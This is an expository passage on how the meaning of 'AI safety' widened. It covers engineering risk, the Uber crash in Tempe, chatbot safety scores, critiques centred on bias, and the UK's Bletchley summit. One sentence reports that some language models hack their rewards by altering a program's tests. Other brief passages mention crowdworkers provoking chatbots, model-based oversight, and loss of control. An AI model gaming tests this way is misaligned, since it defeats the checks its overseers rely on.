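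"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left superintelligence aside because Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios led to speculative and imprecise discussion. The paper also treated privacy, fairness, security and abuse as "related problems" with their own researchers, so a discriminatory hiring tool was not an accident as the paper used the term. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later criticised it for paying too little attention to the institutions around AI systems. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only give people recommendations usually had little potential for harm, though they did mention a language model that produces offensive text while rating it unproblematic.

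### Risk, uncertainty and the average error

Five months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Varshney (2016), a researcher at IBM, approached the subject from safety engineering. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* compared learning systems with power plants and highways, and defined safety as minimising both the risk and the *epistemic uncertainty* of harmful events. An event is harmful only if the severity of its effect on people exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown because somebody lacks knowledge that could in principle be obtained. In the robot cell example, the one-in-100,000 chance of death was a risk, and the possibility that the failure rate was ten times the estimate was an epistemic uncertainty.

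Machine learning usually deals only with risk. An algorithm looks for the model *h* with the lowest average loss on *m* training examples:

average loss = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here *x* is the information about a case, *y* is the right answer, and *L* measures how far the model's answer is from *y*. With enough examples, the average loss comes close to the expected loss on new cases, if the new cases come from the same source.

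Suppose that two programs diagnose patients of a common type and a rare type. Program A is wrong about 1 per cent of the common patients and 50 per cent of the rare ones. Program B is wrong about 2 per cent and 5 per cent. At the hospital that supplied the training data, one patient in 100 is of the rare type, so the average errors are:

A: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% = 1.49%

B: 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 5% = 2.03%

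An algorithm that minimises the average error will choose A. The table shows what happens at hospitals with a different mix of patients.

| Share of patients who are of the rare type | Average error of A | Average error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 1% | 1.49% | 2.03% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 50% | 5% |

A is better only where the rare type makes up less than about 2.2 per cent of patients. If nobody knows the mix at the next hospital, Varshney suggests choosing the model whose worst shortfall is smallest. A model's shortfall for a given mix is its error minus the error of the best model for that mix. With only these two to choose from, A's worst shortfall is 45 percentage points, at a hospital where every patient is of the rare type. B's is one point, at a hospital with no such patients, so B is the choice. Varshney compares the shortfall to the safety margin engineers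 leave between the load they design a structure for and the load that would break it.

An average error rate can also mislead when the mix of patients is known. If errors are independent, a doctor who uses A on three patients of the rare type has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one wrong diagnosis, compared with about one in seven for B. How much harm an error does also matters. Among 10,000 patients at the first hospital, A makes 149 mistakes and B makes 203, but A is wrong about 50 of the rare patients and B about only five of them. If a mistake about a common patient means a repeated test and one about a rare patient means an untreated cancer, B is much safer. It may still not be safe enough. Varshney's definition requires engineers to minimise risk and uncertainty but does not specify when they have done enough. Engineering standards leave that decision to regulators and acceptance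 authorities.

Varshney applies standard engineering remedies to software. Engineers can design a hazard out by using a model simple enough for people to spot when it relies on a quirk in the data. They can also let the model decline to answer and pass a difficult case to a person. Programs often do this only when a case lies near the boundary between two answers, but Varshney warns that distance from the boundary means little for cases unlike any in the training data, so a person should always check those. He also recommends audits and clear instructions for users.

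Varshney's list of harms is already wider than the baseline. He counts loan approval and prison sentencing, as well as medical diagnosis, as applications where safety matters, but not choosing the top news story for a web page. He also treats fairness as a kind of safety factor, under which the risk of harm to a protected group should not greatly exceed the risk to everyone else. As printed, his formula sets a minimum of four-fifths for the ratio of these risks. That would suit favourable outcomes such as job offers, but a ratio of harms needs a maximum. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) keeps his definition and makes explicit that engineers need to minimise uncertainty only where the possible outcomes are harmful.

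### Specification, robustness and assurance

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, turned several of these problems into small computer games. In the AI Safety Gridworlds of Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017), a program moves around a grid and receives a reward it can observe. A second score, hidden from the program, measures how well it does what the designers want. If the two scores differ, the game tests *specification*, meaning whether the designers have told the program what they want. If they are the same, it tests *robustness*, meaning whether the program still behaves well when conditions change or somebody interferes. In one game, described in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), the program must reach a place without making a change to its surroundings that it cannot undo. Ortega and colleagues tried two leading learning algorithms, and neither solved the games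 satisfactorily.

In 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers added *assurance*, which means monitoring and controlling a system while it runs. This brought the scheme closer to safety engineering, where even a well-designed machine needs inspection and a way to stop it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same three categories to introduce policymakers to AI safety, but it limited the field to technical solutions and left out matters such as operator training. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, introduced an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli by comparing AI with bridges. Keeping a bridge standing is part of designing it, so nobody leaves that to a separate team of "bridge not falling down engineers".

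By 2026 researchers had partial remedies for all five of the cleaning robot's problems, but no general solution to any of them. Some language models now hack their rewards by altering a program's tests instead of making the program work. Overseeing these models often means judging work that few people have the time or expertise to check, so companies use other models to help, but those models need checking too. Models still make confident mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, and exploration has become riskier as companies let them act on live computer systems.

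### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its sensors first detected the woman.

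| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
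| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The wrong labels mattered more because each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects.

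By the time the software predicted a collision, avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. In such cases the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert her. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The fear was reasonable, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. After the second was up, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that could prevent a crash. Braking at Uber's limit from the moment the software predicted the collision would have cut the speed at impact from 39 miles an hour to under 20, ignoring the time braking takes to build up.

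The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it may overstate how well the system would have performed. After the crash, the companies solved both problems, and Uber kept Volvo's braking on.

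The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. She had a clear view of the woman throughout, and the NTSB concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been paying attention. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

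The NTSB also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for weaknesses that contributed to the crash. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. In autumn 2017 it had cut the operators in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. It rarely checked the video of its operators, although the checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 of them breaking the rule on phones. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to expect pedestrians in the middle of the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people, but the software made no allowance for them.

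The AI and engineering meanings of safety coincide in this case. A person died, which is a harm that every standard covers and which fits Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident. The case also fits DeepMind's categories: Uber's specification left out people who cross roads where they should not, the tracking was not robust when an object's label changed, and the main means of assurance was a single, barely supervised operator. As with the Mars Polar Lander, no part had broken. The NTSB found no mechanical fault, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure. But someone looking only for the technical solutions that CSET had in mind would have missed the operator's training and supervision, and the decision to leave her alone in the car.

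### Why the word widened

In his essay *Alignment and safety part one*, David Krueger says he believes that people worried about extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015 to make their work respectable, by broadening it to include work such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. Members of the same community later popularised "existential safety" to counter the dilution. Krueger was a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, where the other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

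Krueger was close to these events, and Amodei and colleagues thank him for detailed feedback on their paper. Still, he presents the motive as his own view and cites no document in which anyone states it.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (January 2015) called for research on how to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and more than 11,000 people have signed it. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, described the institute's own purpose in stronger terms, saying it worked "to mitigate existential risks to humanity". According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the letter followed a private conference that the institute organised and helped to fund. Days later Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, saying that "AI safety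 is important". One of these grants supported Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Krueger's account is partly right about the timing. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, distinguished the "AI scientists" who had signed from the "AI safety researchers", giving Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser as examples of the latter. So in early 2015 the phrase could still mean people who worked on extinction, and its meaning broadened afterwards. Yampolskiy had already used a very similar phrase in 2011.

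Amodei and colleagues gave a different reason for choosing their examples. They thought that focusing on practical problems made research more precise, and that solving them would help against both short-term and long-term risks. People can sincerely hold that view and also welcome the respectability it brings, so their explanation does not rule out Krueger's. Varshney's paper is harder to fit into Krueger's account, because it came from IBM, took its definition from the engineering literature, and appeared before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Donors worried about extinction paid for some of the broader work, but "safety" would probably have come to cover ordinary accidents without them.

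The narrower meaning also survived. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a landmark but describes AI safety as a field that "focuses on long-term risks" from AGI. Others chose a more specific name, such as "AGI safety" in Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). A later review by Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found that much of the published research called AI safety deals with practical problems in existing systems.

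### Short-term and long-term safety

For a time, researchers tried to separate the two concerns by calling them "short-term" and "long-term" safety. Short-term safety covered self-driving cars and, according to Krueger, AI ethics, which deals with issues like fairness and accountability. Long-term safety meant preventing extinction.

Krueger objects that these names assume extinction is a distant danger. Someone who thinks a dangerous system could arrive within a few years has no reason to call work on it long-term, and a government that reads the label may decide the work can wait. He also points out that the people who studied fairness and the people who tried to stop cars from crashing worked in almost entirely separate fields.

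Researchers who studied discrimination had their own reasons to dislike the terms. "Short-term" suggests that a problem will soon pass or matters less than later ones, but a prison sentence based on a biased prediction can affect someone for decades, and a biased system can stay in use for years if nobody has to replace it.

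## Bias and offensive content become safety problems, 2019 to 2022

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues left fairness and abuse to other researchers, but by 2022 Google was giving a chatbot a "safety" score that fell when it used racial slurs. Chatbot developers had borrowed this use of "safety" from online platforms, which police what their users post. By then, some researchers also wanted to analyse discrimination with methods developed for aircraft and power plants. That idea came from critics who thought technical AI safety neglected the people on whom companies and governments use AI.

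### From content moderation to chatbots

Online platforms employ people to write rules about what users may post, look for breaches, and remove posts or accounts that break the rules. The industry calls this work *trust and safety*. Marketplaces such as eBay used the phrase around 2000 for fighting fraud, and social networks later applied it to harassment, hate speech and images of child abuse. Some of this material puts people in physical danger, but moderators judge the post itself and rarely learn how it affected anyone. No platform can employ enough people to read everything, so companies also use classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable.

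Chatbots gave developers a reason to use the same tools on their own products. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Chatbots that do not learn from their users can have the same problem, because many were trained on text from public forums that included insults.

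In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook tried several remedies for offensive content. The simplest was to put a classifier between the chatbot and the user. They trained it partly on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for personal attacks. When it flagged the user's message or the chatbot's draft reply, the system could change the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, so it might respond to a cruel remark about somebody's looks by offering to talk about paddleboarding. The use of Wikipedia comments is better evidence that this work drew on content moderation than the shared word "safety", which the two fields could have adopted independently.

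Earlier classifiers caught swearing but missed subtler offence. Xu and colleagues therefore had paid online workers hold nearly 5,800 conversations in which they tried to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive. They then trained a new classifier on most of these conversations. To test it, three people judged each chatbot reply in 180 conversations not used in training. Without a classifier, 55 per cent of the replies were acceptable. A classifier from 2019 raised the share to 78.2 per cent, and the new one to 94.4 per cent.

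Xu and colleagues took a broad view of safety that included gender bias, which they tried to reduce by training the chatbot to use fewer gendered words. They also tried having it avoid politics and religion, where an opinion could upset people, and medical advice, where a mistake could hurt them. Their view was narrower in other respects, and they did not study how a chatbot should answer a user who talks of self-harm. An engineer working from Guide 51 would have started there and had no reason to count gendered words.

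Emily Dinan, who worked on both the 2019 classifier and the 2020 study, described a wider range of failures with other colleagues in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021). In the *instigator effect*, a chatbot produces harmful content itself. In the *yea-sayer effect*, it agrees with a user's hateful remark or fails to object. In the *impostor effect*, it gives dangerous advice to someone who needs a doctor or emergency services. Of the three, this leads most directly to the injuries that engineers worry about. Dinan and her colleagues thought deciding whether to release a chatbot meant weighing values that conflict and change. They offered their tests only as a first look at how an English-language chatbot behaves.

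### Turning safety into a score

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a Google chatbot and made safety one of its three main measures, along with the quality of the conversation and the share of factual claims supported by outside sources.

To measure LaMDA's safety, Google researchers first wrote rules that its replies should never break, under three objectives. The first was to avoid risks of harm, which covered instructions for violent assault and promotion of self-harm, but also gratuitous swearing and investment tips. The second was to avoid unjust effects on people, such as slurs, stereotypes and claims that one group is inferior to another. The third was to avoid harmful misinformation and divisive opinions, including conspiracy theories and support for a political candidate. Crowdworkers and Google employees then held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA,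 some ordinary and others meant to provoke unsafe replies.

Three American raters checked each reply. It counted as safe if, for each objective, at least two of the three said that it did not break the rules. The model's score was the share of its replies that passed:

safety score = replies that count as safe ÷ all replies tested

The test used 1,458 replies to people who were trying to provoke the model. The table gives the results for three versions. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count indicates its size.

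| Version of the model | Safety score | Replies that failed, out of 1,458 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, before safety training | 84.8% | about 222 |
| 137 billion parameters, before safety training | 88.0% | about 175 |
| 137 billion parameters, finished LaMDA | 95.2% | about 70 |

Making the model almost 70 times as large removed 47 failures, and further training removed another 105. Most of that second reduction came from training the model to predict the raters' judgements. It wrote several replies to each message and discarded those it predicted the raters would reject.

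A score of this kind gives the share of replies that raters accept when somebody is trying to provoke the model. It is very different from the robot cell's yearly risk of death, because nobody recorded how often real users would see an unacceptable reply or what would happen to them afterwards. Safety now meant that raters found a sentence acceptable, whereas in system safety it is a property of a whole system in use. *Content safety*, which means keeping a model from producing text or images that people judge offensive or dangerous, still largely works this way. Developers had a practical reason for the change, since they cannot follow what a million users do after reading a reply, but they can ask three people to read it.

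The results depend heavily on how a chatbot is tested. In Xu and colleagues' study of ordinary chat, a classifier flagged 1.8 per cent of the replies from a chatbot whose final training used politer conversations, and 8.1 per cent from a version trained only on Reddit. When testers tried to provoke the chatbots, human judges found 55 per cent of the first one's replies acceptable and 57.2 per cent of the second's, so the first had lost its advantage. Testers also drew out more offensive replies when the researchers told them to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing, and each further message raised the odds of an offensive reply by about 15 per cent.

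LaMDA's safety score also ignores severity. A dirty joke and instructions for poisoning somebody each count as one unsafe reply. Nor did rules about what the model could say necessarily protect the user's health, as one pair of replies shows. Before safety training, the model told a user who felt depressed to take a shower, go for a walk or read a book, then talk to a friend, and finally see a psychiatrist. The finished LaMDA suggested a stand-up comedy show to help the user forget about feeling depressed. A doctor would probably prefer the first answer, but the rules barred the model from giving medical advice.

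Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They wrote that a single number does not show the differences between objectives, that their labels did not record how bad a reply was, and that the method missed slow effects such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot. They had also written the rules for American society.

### Which raters decide

Because only two of the three raters must approve a reply on each objective, a reply can count as safe even when all three think it broke a rule. This happens if one rater finds it harmful, another finds it biased and the third finds it misleading, since each objective still has two votes in favour.

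Majorities can also outvote the people whom a reply insults. Suppose that a fifth of the raters belong to the group in question, that all of them object, and that nobody else notices the insult. With three raters picked at random, the chance that at least two of them approve is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The reply therefore passes about nine times in ten.

Thoppilan and colleagues recruited raters from a range of backgrounds but did not examine how they disagreed. Other researchers found that disagreement was related to people's views and identities. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap and colleagues, 2022) compared American raters' judgements with their political and racial attitudes. Conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call text toxic because it was in African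 American English. Lora Aroyo, who co-wrote the LaMDA paper, later helped to build DICES, a collection of 350 chatbot conversations, each judged by more than 100 raters. Developers can use it to see how opinions vary between groups, which a majority verdict hides.

These disagreements can make a safety filter discriminatory. An earlier study by Sap, which Xu and colleagues cite, found that widely used collections of hate speech associate features of African American English with toxicity. Facebook's filter also checked users' messages. If such a filter learns that association, the chatbot will change the subject on some Black users just because of how they write. This could raise the chatbot's safety score while making it treat people less fairly, even though the score is supposed to measure bias, among other things.

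By 2025 developers had separated some of the harms that LaMDA's score lumped together. They publish a *system card* with a new model, describing the tests it went through. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports the share of replies that another model judged to be within the company's content rules, in separate categories such as hate, harassment and self-harm. OpenAI tests bias separately by giving the model a text, asking something the text does not say, such as which of two people committed a crime, and recording whether the model picks the stereotype. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, puts bias in a chapter on safeguards, with child safety and harmful requests. Both cards still treat offensive content and bias as safety problems, but score them separately from catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which the companies test for under separate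 policies.

### The sociotechnical critique

While chatbot developers were scoring sentences, Raji and Dobbe argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that AI safety needed a wider view of the world around a system. The paper is dated 2024 but cites nothing later than 2020, so its argument belongs to this period. Raji and Dobbe worked at the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies AI's social consequences. They took three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with the cleaning robot and compared them with real failures.

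Part of Raji and Dobbe's argument uses the engineering sense of safety. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He could have taken over from the software at any time, so the car had the interruption mechanism that AI researchers recommend. The NTSB found that he had relied too much on the automation and that the car did not do enough to keep him engaged. Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study how people use a safety feature as well as whether it works, as Leveson had long told engineers.

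Raji and Dobbe go beyond the baseline when they discuss negative side effects. One of their examples is Netflix, which published its subscribers' film ratings, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Researchers showed that outsiders could still identify some subscribers. Subscribers sued in 2009, in *Doe v. Netflix*, and the company dropped its plans for another contest. In the 2016 paper, a side effect was something the designer had overlooked, like the vase. Raji and Dobbe argue that a company may know about a side effect and accept it because the company benefits while the harm falls on other people. They doubt that Netflix would have cancelled the second contest if American law had not protected video records unusually well. Nobody suffered an injury, and a designer with perfect control over the system might have made the same choice.

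Their medical example is weaker. The M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an adviser based on IBM's Watson. The adviser learned from guidelines and journals because privacy law prevented it from using patients' records. Raji and Dobbe write that Watson could not adjust to a new cancer drug in 2018 and that the programme shut down as a result. But the hospital had already broken with IBM by 2017, according to an article they cite. No doctor had trusted the adviser enough to use it on patients, so the project failed without harming any of them.

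Raji and Dobbe also count harms that occur before a system makes any decision, such as poor pay for people who label disturbing images, the use of faces without consent, and carbon emissions from training. They want affected communities to help set safety requirements and to have real ways to object. Under ISO/IEC's definition, which risks are tolerable depends partly on society's values. Raji and Dobbe also want the people affected to have a say in what counts as a harm.

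### Lists of harms

Researchers soon tried to catalogue these wider harms. Weidinger and colleagues, who worked mainly at DeepMind, published *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* in 2022. It sorts 21 risks into six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as revealing private data that the model saw in training
- misinformation
- malicious uses, such as fraud
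- harms from human-computer interaction, such as trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human
- environmental and socioeconomic harms, such as the energy cost of training

The title mentions risks but not safety. Google's LaMDA team still cited an earlier version of this list of social and ethical risks as a check on its own safety rules, and found the two consistent. The list thus became a reference for safety work, though LaMDA's rules about replies could not cover energy use or lost jobs.

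*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023, preprint 2022) covered algorithms more generally. Shelby and colleagues reviewed earlier research and grouped the harms they found into five types. The table gives an example of each type from recruitment.

| Type of harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces the low standing of a social group | A program that writes job adverts describes every engineer as a man |
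| Allocative | A group loses opportunities, resources or information | A screening tool rejects qualified women |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups | Interview software mishears applicants with certain accents |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relationships or a person's privacy or control over their life | A tool infers an applicant's illness and tells the employer |
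| Social system | Society as a whole suffers | Many employers use similar tools, and a group disappears from an occupation |

None of the examples involves injury, damaged property or pollution. An engineer using the baseline could still count some of the consequences, such as an illness caused by losing work, but not the unfair treatment itself.

Fearnley and Habli describe many of these harms as *systemic injustice*, unfairness that social structures produce and sustain. They take their account from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who says that an unjust structure can persist in a complex system that reinforces itself, adapts, and "creates subjects whose identity is shaped to conform to it". Reuters reported in 2018, for example, that Amazon had abandoned a hiring tool that learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Using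 the tool to choose staff would have reinforced the bias, because the next ten years of records would have been even more male. The bias could also have adapted, since engineers made the program ignore the offending words but could not be sure that it would not find other ways to discriminate. Such a system can also shape the people in it. Women who expect rejection may stop applying, and it would then appear from the records that few of them want the work.

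### A hiring tool as a hazard

Engineers had methods that could handle such cases if "loss" means anything that stakeholders find unacceptable, as it does in Leveson's account. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied lessons from Leveson's field, system safety, to AI and argued that preventing harm requires attention to a system's whole life and setting, not just the model. Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, asked 30 people in the AI industry how they managed social and ethical risks and what they thought of two engineering methods, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson helped to develop. The participants thought the methods could structure their work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The study recorded first reactions, so it does not show that STPA reduces discrimination.

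Suppose that a company receives 1,000 applications for a type of job. Software ranks them, and recruiters read only those that it passes. An STPA analysis could then go as follows:

- *Loss.* A qualified applicant misses the chance of a job because of her sex.
- *Hazard.* The ranking treats equally qualified men and women differently, and nobody checks the rejections. The hazard exists even in a week when no women apply.
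- *Unsafe action.* The software rejects a qualified woman whom it would have passed as a man. STPA also looks for actions that are missing, badly timed or stopped too soon, such as a recruiter who never reviews rejections or an audit that ends once the tool is in use.
- *Constraint.* The company must compare the results for equally qualified men and women at set intervals, and must stop using the ranking if the gap exceeds a limit.

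The analyst next diagrams the people and programs that control one another and asks what information each one receives. The company learns how well its new employees do, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done, so the software can keep making the same mistake without anyone noticing. Recruiters could close this gap by interviewing a random sample of the applicants the software rejected.

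Numbers help to set the limit. Let 600 of the applicants be men and 400 women, with 30 per cent of each group qualified, which gives 180 qualified men and 120 qualified women. The software passes only qualified people, but it passes 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women:

men: 180 × 0.6 = 108

women: 120 × 0.4 = 48

At the men's rate, 72 women would have passed, so 24 women lose their chance because of the tool, one in five of those who were qualified. It selects 18 per cent of all male applicants and 12 per cent of all female applicants, a ratio of about 0.67. Since 1978, American regulators have used four-fifths as a rule of thumb, treating a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. If the company adopted four-fifths as its limit, the tool could pass about 58 women, and 14 would still lose their chance. The limit would then serve the same purpose as the figures that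 HSE uses for deaths at work, and somebody would have to justify accepting the remaining 14.

### Diffuse causes and disputed severity

Fearnley and colleagues object that systemic harms are too diffuse for these methods. The harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the technology, so an analyst cannot easily say what caused them or how likely they are. In the hiring example, the same shortlist could have a different cause. Suppose that only 20 per cent of the women are qualified, because universities have discriminated against them, and that the software passes 60 per cent of qualified people of either sex. It then passes 48 of the 80 qualified women. The shortlist is still 108 men and 48 women, and the ratio is still 0.67. But the software now treats equally qualified men and women alike, and repairing it would not help the women who never got the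 training.

Supporters of the engineering approach can answer that accidents usually have several causes too. The crash in Tempe involved the software, the operator and Uber's managers, and investigators could recommend changes without settling how much each had contributed. Similarly, an employer cannot reform the universities, but it can check whether its own tool makes existing disparities worse. It has to compare applicants with the same qualifications, because the overall ratio doesn't separate the tool's effect from disparities that already existed. It also has to agree on what "qualified" means, and past discrimination may have shaped that standard too.

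Severity is harder to settle. A job rejection may matter much more to somebody in a town with one employer than to somebody with five other offers. Lost wages measure part of the harm but not the insult. Engineering standards rely on convention when they rank deaths alongside financial losses, and regulators could adopt similar conventions for discrimination. People would probably dispute those more, because nearly everyone agrees that a death is a grave harm, but people disagree about which inequalities are unjust.

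The engineering approach has most trouble with harms that appear only across many organisations. Suppose that ten employers each use a tool that passes 40 per cent of qualified women. If the ten tools make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all of them reject a particular woman is 0.6¹⁰, or about one in 165. If all ten employers use the same tool and it always gives the same answer, they all reject the same 60 per cent of qualified women. Each employer's audit would show the same figures in both cases. To find the difference, somebody would have to treat the whole labour market as the system, and no single employer has the data or authority to do that.

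## Governments adopt the word and widen it, 2023 to 2024

Until 2023, it was mostly researchers and companies who argued about what "AI safety" covered. Brigitte Nerlich's *AI safety* (Making Science Public, 2024) searched a news database and found that English-language outlets began using the phrase far more often soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Within a year of the release, governments were using the phrase to cover extinction, weapons, fraud and discrimination.

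On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta signed.

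The statement contained no argument, probability or policy. In a preamble that appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that they kept it short because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The signatures are good evidence that many leading researchers took extinction seriously, but they do not help anyone estimate how likely it is. The word "safety" appeared only in the organisation's name, not in the statement itself. The organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, also named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that people were already grappling with.

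In June 2023 the British government announced a global summit on AI safety, which it held on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country's wartime codebreaking centre.

### Four British documents

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK Government's introduction to the event, acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and suggested defining it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The definition includes accidents as well as harm that somebody intends, on any scale from one person to the whole world, and the harm can be physical, psychological, economic or of another kind.

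Unlike ISO/IEC's definition, this one covers any kind of harm and does not mention acceptable risk. It also includes deliberate harm, which engineers usually leave to security staff. Under this definition, a chatbot raises a safety problem if it helps a fraudster write convincing letters or puts someone who writes letters for a living out of work.

Although officials had defined safety broadly enough to include discrimination, they restricted the AI Safety Summit to two dangers. One was misuse, such as a criminal or terrorist using AI in a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems. Officials left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to each country's own policymaking and to international bodies such as the Council of Europe, so that the summit would not duplicate their work.

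The government also published a discussion paper for the summit, the UK Government's *Frontier AI*, which does cover discrimination. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models. The paper sorts their risks into three groups:

- *Societal harms* include unreliable information, lost jobs and biased decisions.
- *Misuse* includes cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns, and help with biological or chemical weapons.
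- *Loss of control* could happen gradually, as people hand over more decisions and find it hard to take them back, or because a system actively seeks influence. The paper reports that many experts consider this very unlikely and many others a real possibility.

Some of the societal harms, such as a chatbot recommending a toxic substance as medicine, are safety matters by any definition. Others are far from the baseline. The paper describes a loss of trust in AI as the "overarching risk" because it would deny future generations the technology's benefits. A safety engineer would more likely consider distrust of a dangerous machine sensible.

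On bias, the paper explains that training data often reflect "historical patterns of systemic injustice". Removing race and gender from the data usually fails to prevent bias, because a model can infer them from names or addresses. Biased output may also end up online and become training data for later models. The paper then connects bias with loss of control by suggesting that discrimination is "a kind of alignment problem", since the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend. Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI, similarly called short-term harms a preview of long-term risks in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*.

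The connection holds only when the bias is unintended. Suppose a bank wants a model to predict which borrowers will repay, and the model does so accurately. It gives low scores to people from one neighbourhood because earlier discrimination left them with lower incomes and no savings. Many people would call this result unjust, but it is not a failure of alignment in the paper's sense, because the model does what its developers asked. Alignment also does not cover Raji and Dobbe's main concern, companies that know about a harm and accept it.

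At the summit, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The signatories listed many issues to address, placing "safety" between "regulation" and "appropriate human oversight", with fairness, human rights and bias mitigation as separate items. They wrote that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, and described misuse and problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They warned of "catastrophic" harm but did not mention extinction.

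On the second day of the summit, the government announced a new body to test advanced models, the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed in 2025. Its founding document, the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), repeats the broad definition of safety but adds the "understanding" of harms to their prevention, and "social" harms to the physical, psychological and economic ones. The institute planned tests in four areas: capabilities that could help an attacker, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that could lead to loss of control. The tests of effects on society were to cover psychological impacts, privacy, democracy and "systemic discrimination".

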